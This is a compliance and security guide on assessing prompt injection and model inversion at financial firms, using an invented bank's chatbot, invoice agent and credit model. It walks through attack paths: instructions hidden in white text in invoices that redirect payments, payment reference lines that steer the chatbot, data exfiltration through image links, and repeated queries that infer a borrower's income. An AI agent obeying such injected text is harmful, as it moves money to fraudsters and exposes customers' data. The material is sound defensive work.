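# Assessing prompt injection and model inversion in financial institutions' cybersecurity programmes

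## The two attacks and where a financial institution is exposed to them

Prompt injection and model inversion are attacks on artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In prompt injection, an attacker supplies text that makes an AI system follow instructions its operator did not intend. In model inversion, an attacker uses a model's outputs to infer information about the people whose data it was trained on. Banks, insurers, brokers and other financial firms already assess cyber risks to their systems and to customer information, the nonpublic personal data that financial rules protect. Both attacks now belong in that assessment because many of these firms have connected AI to customer databases, payments or lending decisions.

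A model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. These examples are its training data. For a lending model, they would be past loans and whether the borrowers repaid them. A language model is trained on very large amounts of text and produces new text in response to an input, called the prompt. Part of the prompt usually comes from the user and part from the firm that built the application. The firm's standing instructions, called the system prompt, set out the model's job and its limits, and users normally do not see them. Retrieval means fetching documents or records when a user asks a question and adding them to the prompt, so that the answer can draw on material that was never in the training data. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that can also use tools and take actions, such as sending email.

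The example here is an invented bank with three AI systems. System A is a customer-service assistant. When a signed-in customer types a question, it retrieves that customer's account records and answers from them. System B is an agent that reads the invoices suppliers email to the bank and drafts payments to settle them. System C is an older kind of system, with no language model, that estimates how likely a loan applicant is to default. The bank trained it on loan files, and outside brokers can submit an applicant's details and get back a score.

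The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems as voluntary guidance. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) separates predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, from generative AI, which produces text or images. C is predictive, while A and B are generative. Within each group, the taxonomy sorts attacks partly by the attacker's goal (interrupting the service, corrupting its output, getting at private information or, for generative systems, misusing them) and partly by what the attacker can do. The two abilities that matter most for the bank are query access and resource control. Query access is the ability to send a model inputs and see its outputs, which customers have with A and brokers have with C. Resource control is the ability to alter material that a system will later take in, which anyone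 who can email the bank an invoice has with B.

### Prompt injection

Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in September 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection, in which a stranger types database commands into a field such as a username box and a carelessly written program runs them. Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble had reported the weakness to OpenAI that May as "command injection", according to Wikipedia. The analogy holds because the builders of AI applications join their own instructions and other people's text into one prompt, and a language model cannot reliably tell the two apart. A programmer can stop SQL injection by passing the command and the data to the database separately, but this remedy does not carry over to language models. Willison at first hoped for something similar, but by April 2023 he thought it extremely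 difficult, perhaps impossible, because of how the models work.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. A customer might type a message into A's chat window that overrides the system prompt, hoping to see the bank's instructions or make A look up something it should not.

Indirect prompt injection, which Kai Greshake and colleagues described in 2023, hides the attacker's text in content that the system reads. An invoice might carry a line of white type on a white background, invisible to a clerk, that directs B to pay a different account. The sender never logs in to anything. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, points out in *Understanding Generative AI and Prompt Injection Fundamentals* that the attack needs no intrusion because the system already has legitimate access to the firm's data. System A is also open to indirect injection, which is easier to miss, because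 account records contain words that outsiders wrote. Someone who sends a customer a very small payment can fill in the reference line, and A may retrieve that line the next time the customer asks about recent transactions.

People often say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, as Willison (2024) complained. Jailbreaking is an attempt to get past the safety restrictions that a developer built into the model, such as a refusal to help with weapons. Under Willison's definitions, an attack is prompt injection only if somebody has joined trusted and untrusted text. Other sources separate the two less clearly. Vassilev and colleagues class a jailbreak as a user's attack on output restrictions, but they also describe attackers delivering jailbreaks through injected text. In FS-ISAC's *Adversarial AI Frameworks* (2024), a taxonomy from the financial sector's body for sharing threat information,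 "jailbreak" means a lasting state in which the model ignores its safeguards without further effort from the attacker.

Because of this distinction, a vendor's good results on jailbreak tests are weak evidence that B is safe. A customer who gets A to write something obscene has bypassed the developer's restrictions and embarrassed the bank. But an invoice can redirect a payment without breaking those restrictions, since drafting payments is B's job and the false draft looks like any other.

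### Model inversion and its neighbours

Strictly, "model inversion" means using a model's outputs to infer or reconstruct features of the data behind it. The term is older than "prompt injection" and dates to August 2014, when Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, used a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin to predict patients' genetic markers.

The 2014 method applies quite directly to System C. Suppose a dishonest employee at a brokerage has seen a borrower's score in a colleague's file and knows the borrower's age, postcode and loan amount, but not their income. The employee submits those details repeatedly, changing only the income, and notes which incomes reproduce the known score. The most common of those incomes is the best guess. The attack does not require the borrower's file to have been in the training data, because it relies on the general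 relation between income and score. However, Fredrikson and colleagues found that their attack did somewhat better on people whose records had been in the training data.

*Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) introduced a second version a year later, which uses the confidence figures that many models return with their answers. The attacker starts from a category and searches for the input that the model scores as most typical of it. In a face-recognition model, each category is one person, so the search can produce a recognisable portrait. On C, the categories would be "defaults" and "repays", so the search would produce a composite defaulter who need not resemble any actual borrower. The first version, which guesses a named person's missing detail, is therefore the main concern for a credit model.

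Vassilev and colleagues classify model inversion as a form of data reconstruction, one of the privacy attacks on predictive AI. They describe it as recovering typical members of a category, and use a separate term, attribute inference, for guessing a hidden detail from partial knowledge. Under these definitions, the original warfarin attack looks more like attribute inference than model inversion. The strict sense of model inversion used here covers both.

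Two other attacks are closely related to model inversion. Membership inference uses a model's outputs to work out whether a given person's record was in its training data. Vassilev and colleagues trace it to work by Homer and colleagues on genomic statistics and say its present name was widely used in roughly the five years before 2025. For C, a positive result shows that the person once had a loan with the bank, which often matters little. If the bank had trained a model only on customers in debt counselling, a positive result would reveal that the person had been in debt counselling. Training-data extraction, which applies to generative AI, gets a model to reproduce passages or records from its training data. Carlini and colleagues were the first to demonstrate it in practice on language models. C returns only a score, so it cannot reproduce a loan file. Model inversion, membership inference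 and training-data extraction can together be called data leakage attacks.

Documents written for compliance staff define model inversion much more loosely. Future of Privacy Forum's *Warning Signs* (2019) describes it as a way to "recreate the actual data the model was originally trained upon", which Vassilev and colleagues say it cannot directly do. Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Cyber Glossary* gives a similar definition. FS-ISAC treats model inversion and training-data reconstruction as one item and describes it as inferring sensitive information about the training data. That description is broad enough to cover membership inference, although FS-ISAC lists that separately. FS-ISAC also includes data obtained through prompt injection under the same heading, which makes it easy to call any leak of private data "inversion", even when the data came from a record the system had just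 retrieved. That usage is wrong because a retrieved record may never have been in the training data.

Common definitions would help. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* announced a shared AI Lexicon for the financial sector, saying that inconsistent terminology had caused problems for governance and oversight. The Lexicon includes prompt injection, but the law firm ZwillGen notes that the Lexicon is optional and does not control how anyone interprets a regulation or contract. A bank that asks a vendor about "model inversion" would do better to describe the attack it has in mind.

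### How the attacks differ and where they meet

Prompt injection manipulates a system while it runs, whereas data leakage attacks extract information the model retained from its training data. The bank therefore has to respond to them differently. If instructions hidden in invoices are manipulating B, the bank can disconnect B from the payment system the same day. If C's answers are revealing facts about borrowers, deleting their loan files from the database won't stop the leak, because C has already been trained on them. The bank has to limit who can query C, reduce what its answers reveal, or retrain it.

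The two attacks overlap when injected text makes a system disclose records. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a model inside an email program that an attacker prompts to forward messages to an outside inbox. They also note that users can sometimes get rows of a database out of a retrieval system by asking for them. If an injected instruction made A fetch and display another customer's balance, it would breach that customer's privacy. Differential privacy, a training method that adds noise so that one person's record can change the model's behaviour only within a stated limit, would not prevent this, because A would have taken the balance from the bank's database and placed it in the model's input. A lookup that accepts only the signed-in customer's account number would prevent it.

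The two attacks also overlap in the other direction, because attackers can use prompts to extract training data. Vassilev and colleagues therefore discuss training-data extraction alongside other attacks that users make through prompts. An assessor can distinguish these cases by where the record was when the attacker reached it. If it was in the model's input, the assessor should look at retrieval and permissions; if it was in the model itself, the assessor should look at the training data and what the outputs reveal.

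On that basis the bank's exposure looks like this:

| System | Who can reach it | Prompt injection | Data leakage attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, customer-service assistant | Customers, by typing; outsiders, through text in account records | Direct and indirect | Possible if training included customer information |
| B, invoice agent | Anyone who can email an invoice | Mainly indirect, with payments at stake | Possible if training included invoices or other private records |
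| C, credit-default model | Brokers, by submitting applicants' details | None while its inputs are numbers and fixed categories | Model inversion and membership inference |

The conditions in the table can change with little notice. A vendor might retrain A's model on old customer chats, or the bank might add a language model to summarise applicants' letters before C scores them. Either change would require filling in a cell that was empty.

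### What a risk assessment contains

A cybersecurity risk assessment is a structured judgement of what could go wrong with a firm's systems and information, how much harm would follow, and whether the firm's defences are adequate. Other parts of the security programme depend on it. New York's financial regulator, for instance, requires banks to base their programmes, policies and procedures on one, according to American Banker's *New York's top banking cop issues warning about AI's security risks*.

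A threat is whoever or whatever could cause harm, which in System B's case is a fraudster posing as a supplier. The vulnerability is the weakness the fraudster exploits, which is that B's language model takes in the invoice and the bank's own instructions together. Likelihood is the chance that an attack happens and succeeds within a given period. Impact is the damage from a successful attack, in stolen money, exposed records, legal consequences and lost trust. Controls are measures that lower likelihood or impact, such as a rule that B may draft payments only to accounts already on file. Inherent risk is the risk before controls, and residual risk is what remains after counting them. Managers then have to decide whether to accept the residual risk.

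Vassilev and colleagues likewise measure risk by the extent of the threat and the severity of the outcome. They do not recommend an acceptable level of risk, because that level depends too much on the use. FS-ISAC leaves each firm to determine its own risk tolerance and residual risk for much the same reason.

FS-ISAC's ratings of inherent risk show why the two attacks need separate entries. It rates prompt injection as medium for language models that an outside provider manages and high for open-source models that a firm runs on its own machines, because it regards the latter as lacking built-in defences. It rates privacy leakage as high where several organisations share a provider's model and medium where the firm runs an open-source model itself. By these ratings, a bank that moved A onto its own machines to protect customer information would lower its risk of privacy leakage but raise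 its risk of prompt injection. The ratings are from February 2024 and are very broad. They are based on where the model runs, but for an agent like B the power to draft payments probably matters more.

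## Working out what the rules require the institution to assess

The main US cybersecurity rules for financial firms do not mention prompt injection or model inversion. A firm with a system exposed to these attacks must still assess both, because the rules require it to assess risks to its systems or customer information generally. Regulators name the attacks in guidance, which explains how they interpret their rules or recommends good practice. They can penalise a firm for breaking a rule, but departing from guidance is not in itself a violation. Recording prompt injection as "required by FINRA" is therefore a mistake, as is omitting it because no rule names it.

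### Which rules apply to which firm

Which rules apply depends partly on who licenses the firm. New York's cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR Part 500, applies to anyone who operates under a licence, charter or similar authorisation under the state's banking, insurance or financial services laws, even if another agency also regulates them. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026), this includes state-chartered banks and trust companies, New York-licensed branches of foreign banks, insurers, brokers and holders of the state's virtual-currency licence. Part 500 generally does not apply to a national bank, even one with its head office in Manhattan, because national banks are chartered by a federal agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). An insurance agency owned by that bank may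 still need a New York licence, and would then have to comply.

The federal duties come from the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which required several agencies to set standards for protecting customer information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set them for mortgage brokers, finance companies and other non-banks in its Safeguards Rule. The federal bank regulators issued joint guidelines for banks, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Regulation S-P for brokers, investment advisers and funds.

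The hypothetical bank with Systems A, B and C would fall under the joint guidelines whatever its charter. If New York chartered it, Part 500 would also apply, but the OCC would not supervise it. The loan brokers who query System C have their own duties, probably under the FTC's rule.

### New York's Part 500

Section 500.9 requires each firm to conduct a periodic risk assessment of its information systems that is "sufficient to inform the design of the cybersecurity program". The definitions in the *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023), the New York Department of Financial Services' (NYDFS) latest revision of the regulation, determine most of the assessment's scope. An information system is any organised set of electronic resources for collecting, processing, using or sharing information. A, B and C all meet this definition, which does not exclude a system for containing a model.

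The definition of a "cybersecurity event" is broad enough to cover both attacks. It includes any attempt, successful or not, to gain unauthorised access to, disrupt or misuse an information system. The word "misuse" matters because neither the fraudster who emails an invoice to B nor the employee who queries C about a borrower's income has to break in.

The definition of "nonpublic information" is less helpful. For an individual, it means identifying details combined with a social security number, driving licence number, account or card number, security code or biometric record. It also covers most health information, and business information whose exposure would seriously harm the firm. It does not obviously cover a borrower's name together with an income inferred from C. An assessor who starts by listing nonpublic information and asking what could expose each item might therefore never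 consider model inversion.

The regulation defines a risk assessment more widely, to include risks to individuals and customers that result from operating an information system, whether or not nonpublic information is involved. This wider reading seems better, because section 500.9, which sets out the assessment itself, requires the firm to consider the particular risks of its business operations as well as the information it holds. A firm could argue for the narrower reading, since the first function that section 500.2(b) lists for the cybersecurity programme is to assess risks to stored nonpublic information, but the wider reading is safer to work from.

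#### When the firm has to update the assessment

Before the 2023 amendment, a firm had to update its assessment as reasonably necessary to address changes. It must now do so at least once a year and whenever a change in the business or its technology causes a material change to its cyber risk. If in March the bank gives B the power to draft payments, it cannot wait until a December review to update the assessment.

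Other changes are harder to judge. A vendor might replace the language model behind A without changing anything the bank's staff can see, and the new model might be easier or harder to manipulate. The regulation does not list material changes, so the bank would do well to decide in advance which changes will reopen the assessment, such as a new source of documents, a new tool for an agent or retraining on customer records.

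NYDFS's *Section 500.9* also requires the firm to follow written policies when it carries out the assessment and to document the result. The department can ask to see the documents, so a security team that discussed prompt injection but wrote nothing down would have little evidence to give an examiner.

#### What follows from the assessment

Section 500.2(b) requires the firm to base its cybersecurity programme on the assessment, so a risk left out of the assessment tends to be left out of the programme too. If the bank's assessment does not mention instructions hidden in invoices, the people who plan its security tests have no particular reason to test B with an invoice that contains them.

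Section 500.5 requires the firm to commission or conduct penetration tests, in which testers try to defeat a system's security, at least once a year and from both inside and outside its systems. The firm must also run automated vulnerability scans and manually review whatever the scans do not cover. The risk assessment determines how often the firm scans, and the firm must promptly scan or review again after a material system change.

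These requirements were not written with language models in mind. An ordinary scanner looks for known software flaws, which do not include B's inability to tell its instructions from the text of an invoice. The requirement for manual review may fit B better. An attempt to make B ignore its payment limits could also count as penetration testing, which the regulation defines as trying to "circumvent or defeat the security features" of a system. The regulation does not prescribe a method for testing a model, but a bank's testing policies must accord with its risk assessment. A bank that rated prompt injection as B's greatest danger but tested only the server B runs on would find it hard to show that the two match.

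Section 500.19 exempts the smallest firms from the testing duties, but not from the risk assessment.

#### Why Part 500 has no AI section

According to Alston & Bird, the department considered but declined to add new sections on AI and large language models during the 2023 amendment, and said it would keep the subject under review. It also said it expected firms to take AI-related cyber risks into account in their assessments and programmes. This statement is good evidence of how the department reads section 500.9, because it was part of the official response to public comments on the rule. The reading also fits the section's text, which requires that the assessment allow the firm to revise its controls in response to "technological developments and evolving threats".

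### The federal safeguards rules

The FTC's rule, at 16 CFR 314.4(b), requires a firm to identify "reasonably foreseeable" internal and external risks that could let someone disclose, misuse, alter or destroy customer information without permission. The firm must also judge whether its safeguards are sufficient to control these risks. Northern Michigan University's *Risk assessment for information security*, a compliance record, reproduces the provision from the 2003 edition of the rule, which reaches universities because they make student loans. When the FTC rewrote the rule in 2021, it kept the phrase "reasonably foreseeable" and added that the assessment must be in writing, with criteria for evaluating risks and an account of how the firm will mitigate or accept each one. Firms that hold information on fewer than 5,000 consumers are exempt from the requirement for a written assessment.

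The bank regulators' Interagency Guidelines Establishing Information Security Standards are binding in practice, despite their name. Congress ordered the agencies to set the standards, and a regulator can require a bank that falls short to correct the problem. Each bank must identify reasonably foreseeable threats to customer information, assess their likelihood and potential damage, and assess whether its policies and systems are sufficient to control them. It must also adjust its programme when technology changes.

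Both sets of rules protect customer information, which limits their scope. If an injected instruction made System A show one customer another's balance, that would plainly be an unauthorised disclosure. Using C to infer a borrower's income would probably be one too, since the attack would reveal information the bank collected in confidence. The same method could estimate the income of someone who never dealt with the bank, but it is less clear that the rules protect that person.

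System B falls largely outside the Gramm-Leach-Bliley rules. A false invoice that sends the bank's money to a fraudster need not expose or alter any customer's information. A bank that based its assessment only on these rules could therefore miss what may be its most expensive AI failure. Part 500 would cover that failure as misuse of an information system. A bank not subject to New York's regulation would have to rely on the general federal standards for safe and sound banking, which call for adequate internal controls.

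Regulation S-P implies a duty to assess threats but does not prescribe a separate risk assessment. FINRA's *Cybersecurity Effective Practices* summarises Rule 30(a), which requires brokers to have written policies and procedures for safeguarding customer information. These must include a programme for detecting, responding to and recovering from unauthorised access, and procedures for overseeing service providers. The policies must also be reasonably designed to protect against anticipated threats to customer information, and a broker can hardly design them without first working out what the threats are. Because the duty is only implied, a broker has more freedom over the form of the assessment than a New York insurer has.

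### What US guidance adds

#### New York's letters

New York's department has written to firms about AI and cybersecurity twice. Its October 2024 letter imposed no new requirements. *New York* (Skeath, McMurrough and Lauber, 2025) quotes the department's view that Part 500 already obliged firms to assess threats to their business, "including those posed by AI". The letter covered four risks. Two come from attackers, who can use AI to impersonate people, for example with faked voices, and to speed up ordinary hacking. The other two come from the firm's own use of AI, which can involve large stores of nonpublic information and dependence on outside vendors.

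According to Mayer Brown's *New York State Department of Financial Services Issues Industry Letter* (2024), firms should update their assessments to cover their own AI and attackers' use of AI. Alston & Bird add vendors' AI and possible vulnerabilities in AI applications. This scope extends well beyond deepfakes and includes all three of the bank's systems.

The department comes closest to addressing model inversion when it advises firms to consider monitoring for "unusual query behaviors" that might indicate an attempt to extract nonpublic information. Alston & Bird connect this advice with NIST's category of privacy attacks, which includes model inversion. The advice suits System C well, because monitoring would make it easy to spot an employee who submits the same applicant's details forty times and changes only the income.

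In its letters of May 2026, the department was mainly concerned that attackers could use frontier AI models, the most capable ones available, to find and exploit software flaws faster. One letter addressed that danger directly, and the other listed defensive measures for any period of heightened threat. The letters have less to do with prompt injection and model inversion than their subject suggests. Data Protection Report's *NYDFS issues guidance in a heightened cybersecurity environment* (2026) suggests that the advice to restrict and validate inputs was probably meant to reduce prompt injection, among other attacks. This is not a strong inference, because programmers validated inputs long before language models existed, partly to stop SQL injection, and a check on an invoice's format will not catch an instruction written in ordinary English.

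Davis Wright Tremaine listed eight topics the department might ask firms about after the May letters, including how quickly they fix software, how they test AI-generated code and whether their backups are adequate. None concerns attacks on a firm's own models. The letters give a firm good reason to update its risk assessment, but they add little guidance on what to write about A, B or C.

#### FINRA's three documents

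FINRA's introduction to prompt injection is the most direct of the US texts. It defines the attack, describes its indirect form and explains why both matter to a broker's cybersecurity programme. FINRA considers the risk serious at firms of every size, though for different reasons. Small firms usually buy their AI and depend on the vendor's security. Midsize firms connect AI to sensitive data across several business units, and at large firms it may reach customer databases and trading systems. But the introduction states no duty and does not discuss model inversion.

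*GenAI*, the chapter on generative AI in FINRA's 2026 oversight report, is milder. FINRA advises that firms "may want to consider" whether their cybersecurity programmes adequately cover the risks of the generative AI that they or their vendors use. It also reminds firms that its rules are technologically neutral and continue to apply when a firm adopts a new tool. The chapter does not mention prompt injection or model inversion by name.

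The twelve areas of practice that FINRA published in August 2026 also include neither attack, and they create no new requirements or interpretations of existing ones. The useful part for an assessor is FINRA's advice to consider emerging threats and to reassess risks after significant changes in operations, technology or the threat environment. A broker that follows this advice would reassess its risks on much the same timetable as a firm under Part 500, although only the New York firm is required to do so.

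#### The OCC's division between older and newer models

The OCC treats a model like C differently from systems like A and B. Its Bulletin 2026-13 contains principles for model risk management, which means checking that a model is sound and that people use it properly. The OCC revised these principles jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The revision explicitly excluded generative and agentic AI (Orrick, 2026), but the principles apply to C because it is neither.

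On 4 November 2026 the OCC addressed the excluded systems in Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*. "Super intelligence" is the US administration's new term for what the law calls artificial intelligence, so it covers ordinary chatbots. The bulletin introduced a framework for bank examiners, which the OCC describes in a footnote as more applicable to generative and agentic systems. A and B therefore belong under the framework. If the bank used a language model to summarise applicants' letters for C, the combined system would fall on both sides of the division.

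The OCC's framework for bank examiners sets no expectations for banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), it contains no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. A bank that copied the framework's headings into a compliance checklist would be treating advice to examiners as a rule.

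It is still worth reading because it shows what an examiner may ask about. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the cybersecurity part, under which a bank may treat an agent's permissions and tools as part of its attack surface, the places where an attacker can get at a system. On that view, B's power to draft payments is an exposure to record, however good its language model is. The OCC similarly gives the example of a simple agent that can initiate transactions, which could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting.

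The OCC also told examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. This is a reason for the bank to include prompt injection and model inversion in its existing cybersecurity assessment, alongside phishing and stolen passwords, and not only in a separate AI document that the security team may not read.

A bank may have extensive validation records for C, its credit model, showing that the scores are accurate and the data suitable. Those records don't show whether C is vulnerable to model inversion, since a credit model can predict defaults very well and still reveal a borrower's income to someone who queries it repeatedly. The bank has to assess that vulnerability separately, even though C is the system its risk managers understand best.

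### Whether the attacks are "reasonably foreseeable"

The argument for including the two attacks starts with the federal safeguards rules, which require a firm to identify reasonably foreseeable risks or threats. A risk can be foreseeable without appearing on a regulator's list. Researchers demonstrated model inversion in 2014, and the term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. FS-ISAC published its ratings for prompt injection and privacy leakage in February 2024. NIST describes both attacks in its taxonomy, and FINRA has explained prompt injection to brokers in plain language. A bank that now connects an agent to its inbox and its payment system would struggle to argue that a prompt injection hidden in an invoice was unforeseeable.

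Guidance cannot create duties. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before it can bind anyone, and it could skip those steps if a web page were equally binding. New York's Department of Financial Services, FINRA and the OCC have all said that the documents described here impose no new requirements. The federal bank regulators went further in 2021, adopting rules that confirm that supervisory guidance does not have the force of law and that they will not bring enforcement actions based on it.

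I think this reply is correct about where duties come from, but it does not defeat the argument.

The safeguards rules already impose the duty. The warnings are only evidence of what a firm could have anticipated, as a newspaper report or an academic paper might be, but they make it hard for the firm to claim that it could not have foreseen the risk.

A document can be a rule under the Congressional Review Act without being something a regulator can fine a bank for ignoring. The Act concerns which documents agencies must submit to Congress, and it defines a rule broadly. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, reports that the Government Accountability Office found the earlier model risk guidance to be a rule under the Act. The article concludes that the guidance carried full supervisory expectations despite its label, but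 the finding does not by itself establish that. The article is more persuasive in predicting that examiners will keep asking about the systems the new guidance leaves out.

The foreseeability argument is stronger for prompt injection than for model inversion. FINRA has addressed prompt injection directly, and the weakness exists wherever a language model reads text from outsiders. The public evidence on model inversion comes more from research papers and technical taxonomies, and the risk depends on what a model returns and who can query it. A bank with a model like C should still assess model inversion, because outsiders can submit queries and get scores back. A firm whose only model runs on one analyst's computer, with no output going to anyone else, could dismiss the attack in one sentence.

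A firm must assess any foreseeable attack, but foreseeability does not determine the risk rating or oblige the firm to buy a particular product. The bank might reasonably conclude that model inversion against C is a low risk because it has only six brokers, limits their queries and returns a rounded score. It would then have met its duty to assess the attack, provided those facts were true and it had written them down.

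#### How regulators have enforced the duty

Regulators penalise firms over inadequate risk assessments. In October 2022 New York's department announced a $4.5 million penalty against EyeMed Vision Care, a vision insurer, after an intruder got into an email account containing several years of customers' information. Nine employees had shared the account's login details. The lack of an adequate risk assessment was one of several violations the department found after the breach. The case did not involve AI, but it is a useful precedent because the shared mailbox was an ordinary weakness that Part 500 did not mention by name either.

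Regulators can also cite guidance in enforcement cases without relying on it as the legal basis. According to Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI*, the department has cited earlier industry letters in consent orders, the settlements that close its cases under Part 500. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the department to ask firms how they weighed the May 2026 recommendations. Data Protection Report advises firms to record which recommended practices they adopted and why, since a reasoned refusal is much easier to defend than an undocumented one. The same applies to assessments of the two attacks: for prompt injection against C, a firm could defend the entry "Not applicable, because this model accepts only numbers", but not a blank one.

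### The European Union

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and many other financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to continuously identify all sources of risk from information and communication technology, and to assess the cyber threats and vulnerabilities relevant to their business. They must review their risk scenarios at least once a year, and all but the smallest must also carry out a risk assessment after each major change to their systems. DORA does not mention either attack by name, but the duty to identify "all sources" of risk gives a firm less room for omissions than the American phrase does. The duty is also not confined to customer information, so it covers B's payments as well as A's account records.

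In guidance published in December 2025, BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, interpreted DORA's general duties as covering attacks on AI systems. Much as with Part 500 and New York's letters, the regulation imposes the binding duty and the guidance applies it to AI.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to naming the attacks. It requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the protections must address several kinds of attack, including inputs designed to make a model err and "confidentiality attacks", a term that fits model inversion and membership inference. The article does not name prompt injection, but its wording on altering a system's outputs is broad enough to include it.

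Article 15, however, applies only to high-risk systems. The Act classes most systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, which would include C if its applicants are people rather than companies. Customer-service assistants and invoice agents are not normally high-risk. Article 15 would therefore require protection against model inversion for C, while prompt injection against B would fall under DORA. The main duty rests on the provider, the organisation that develops a system or puts it into service under its own name, so a bank that builds its own credit model cannot pass the duty to a vendor. EU lawmakers have postponed these requirements to December 2027 for systems such as C, so a European bank that assesses C today does so because of DORA.

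### The texts compared

Where a text describes something close to one of the attacks without using its name, the last column gives the description.

| Text | Status | Who it covers | Mention of the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 23 NYCRR Part 500 | Binding | Firms licensed under New York's banking, insurance or financial services laws | Neither |
| FTC Safeguards Rule, 16 CFR 314.4(b) | Binding | Non-bank financial firms | Neither |
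| Interagency security guidelines | Binding, despite the name | Banks | Neither |
| SEC Regulation S-P, Rule 30(a) | Binding | Brokers, investment advisers and funds | Neither |
| New York's letter, October 2024 | Guidance | Firms under Part 500 | Unusual queries that may be attempts to extract data |
| New York's letters, May 2026 | Guidance | Firms under Part 500 | Validation of inputs |
| FINRA's prompt injection page | Guidance | FINRA's member brokers | Prompt injection, including indirect |
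| FINRA's 2026 oversight report, generative AI chapter | Guidance | FINRA's member brokers | Neither |
| FINRA's cybersecurity practices, August 2026 | Guidance | FINRA's member brokers | Neither |
| OCC's framework, November 2026 | Guidance for examiners | Banks that the OCC supervises | Agents' permissions as part of the attack surface |
| DORA | Binding | EU financial firms | Neither |
| BaFin's guidance, December 2025 | Guidance | German financial firms under DORA | Attacks on AI systems |
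| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding from December 2027 for credit models | Mainly providers of high-risk AI systems | "Confidentiality attacks", which would include model inversion |

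## Listing the AI systems, including bought ones, and tracing what enters and leaves them

The first practical step is to list every AI system the firm uses, including those it bought and those added as features to software it already had. Part 500 requires firms to keep an inventory of their information systems, with details such as each system's owner, location and sensitivity. FINRA advises brokers to list data flows as well as hardware, software and cloud services, whoever provides them. An ordinary inventory would show that the bank's accounts department runs an invoice tool, System B, but probably not that anyone who knows the department's email address can send text to B's language model.

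### What each entry must hold

To assess prompt injection and the data leakage attacks, the bank needs to record seven things about each system:

- the model and its version, because test results for one version may not hold for the next
- the data that went into training it, including any fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, such as the bank's own chat records)
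- the sources it retrieves from
- everyone whose words can end up in those sources
- the tools it can use, and its permissions in each
- everyone who can query it, and how often
- every place its outputs go, including logs.

To find out whose words can reach a source, it is better to ask who composes the text than who has a login. A stranger can add a line to the account records by sending a customer a penny with a message in the reference field. But if an assessor asks the team that runs System A who can write to those records, the team will probably misread the question and name the few employees with access to the database.

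The OCC's framework for examiners describes a similar record. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may document what a system is and is not designed to do, who or what may invoke it, what data it may access, what actions it could take and when a person should review or suspend it. Those last details are worth adding to the seven. However, the list omits who can write to a system's sources, so a bank that followed it alone could overlook indirect prompt injection.

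Outputs need the same care because they often become inputs themselves. Morrison Foerster notes that a bank may consider the new data that a system creates in prompts, outputs, logs and embeddings (numerical versions of text that retrieval systems search). A's chat logs contain customers' balances. If the vendor keeps those logs and later fine-tunes a model on them, customer information will enter the model by a route that nobody listed.

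OpenAI advises companies to consider where an agent is hosted and to make its actions auditable. Without a log of what B read before drafting each payment, the bank could not work out afterwards which invoice had contained the instruction.

### Tracing text from an outsider to an action or a disclosure

Once the entries are complete, the assessor can follow a piece of text from the outsider who wrote it to the harm it could do. For B, the path has six steps:

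1. A fraudster emails an invoice that contains an instruction in white type.
2. The bank's software converts the attachment to plain text, and the white type becomes as readable to the model as the rest.
3. B's software joins this text to the bank's instructions and the supplier's record in one prompt.
4. The model produces a draft payment with the fraudster's account number.
5. The draft joins a queue in the payment system.
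6. A clerk approves the queue, and the money leaves.

At each step the assessor asks what would stop the text, and whether that check depends on the model behaving as intended. Here, only the clerk's approval appears to be independent of the model. But if the approval screen left out the account number, the clerk would see a familiar supplier and a correct amount, and approve the payment. The assessor has to look at the screen, because a procedure manual will only record that a person approves every payment.

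It also helps to work backwards from everything a system can do. B can draft payments and email suppliers about missing details. It can also update supplier records, because someone wanted it to correct phone numbers, but those records also hold the suppliers' bank accounts. An injected instruction could therefore make B change the account on file first, which would defeat a rule that B may pay only accounts on file. An assessor who traced only the path from invoice to payment would have missed this.

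In System A, the message in the penny payment's reference line enters the prompt with the customer's balance. Although A can reply only to that customer, the balance can still leave the bank if the chat window loads images or displays links from outside, because the web address of an image or link can carry account details to whoever runs that site. If the window shows only plain text, the worst result is probably a misleading message, such as a request to ring a fraudster's number.

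The trace should continue until the text reaches a place where nothing can act on it. If A saves a summary of each chat to the customer's file, and a staff tool later reads that file, what the customer types can influence a tool the customer has never seen.

### Two quick tests for prompt injection

Tracing takes time, and a large bank may have hundreds of systems. An assessor can use two short tests to decide which to trace first.

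In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned against giving one system three abilities: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could control, and a way to send data out. An attacker can easily trick such a system into fetching private data and sending it away. Willison noted that researchers had shown such attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot and two other products in the preceding few weeks. Vendors promptly fixed almost all the cases he had collected, usually by closing the route by which the data left. This suggests checking first how data can leave each system, since turning off outside links and images is easier than making a language model ignore an attacker's instructions.

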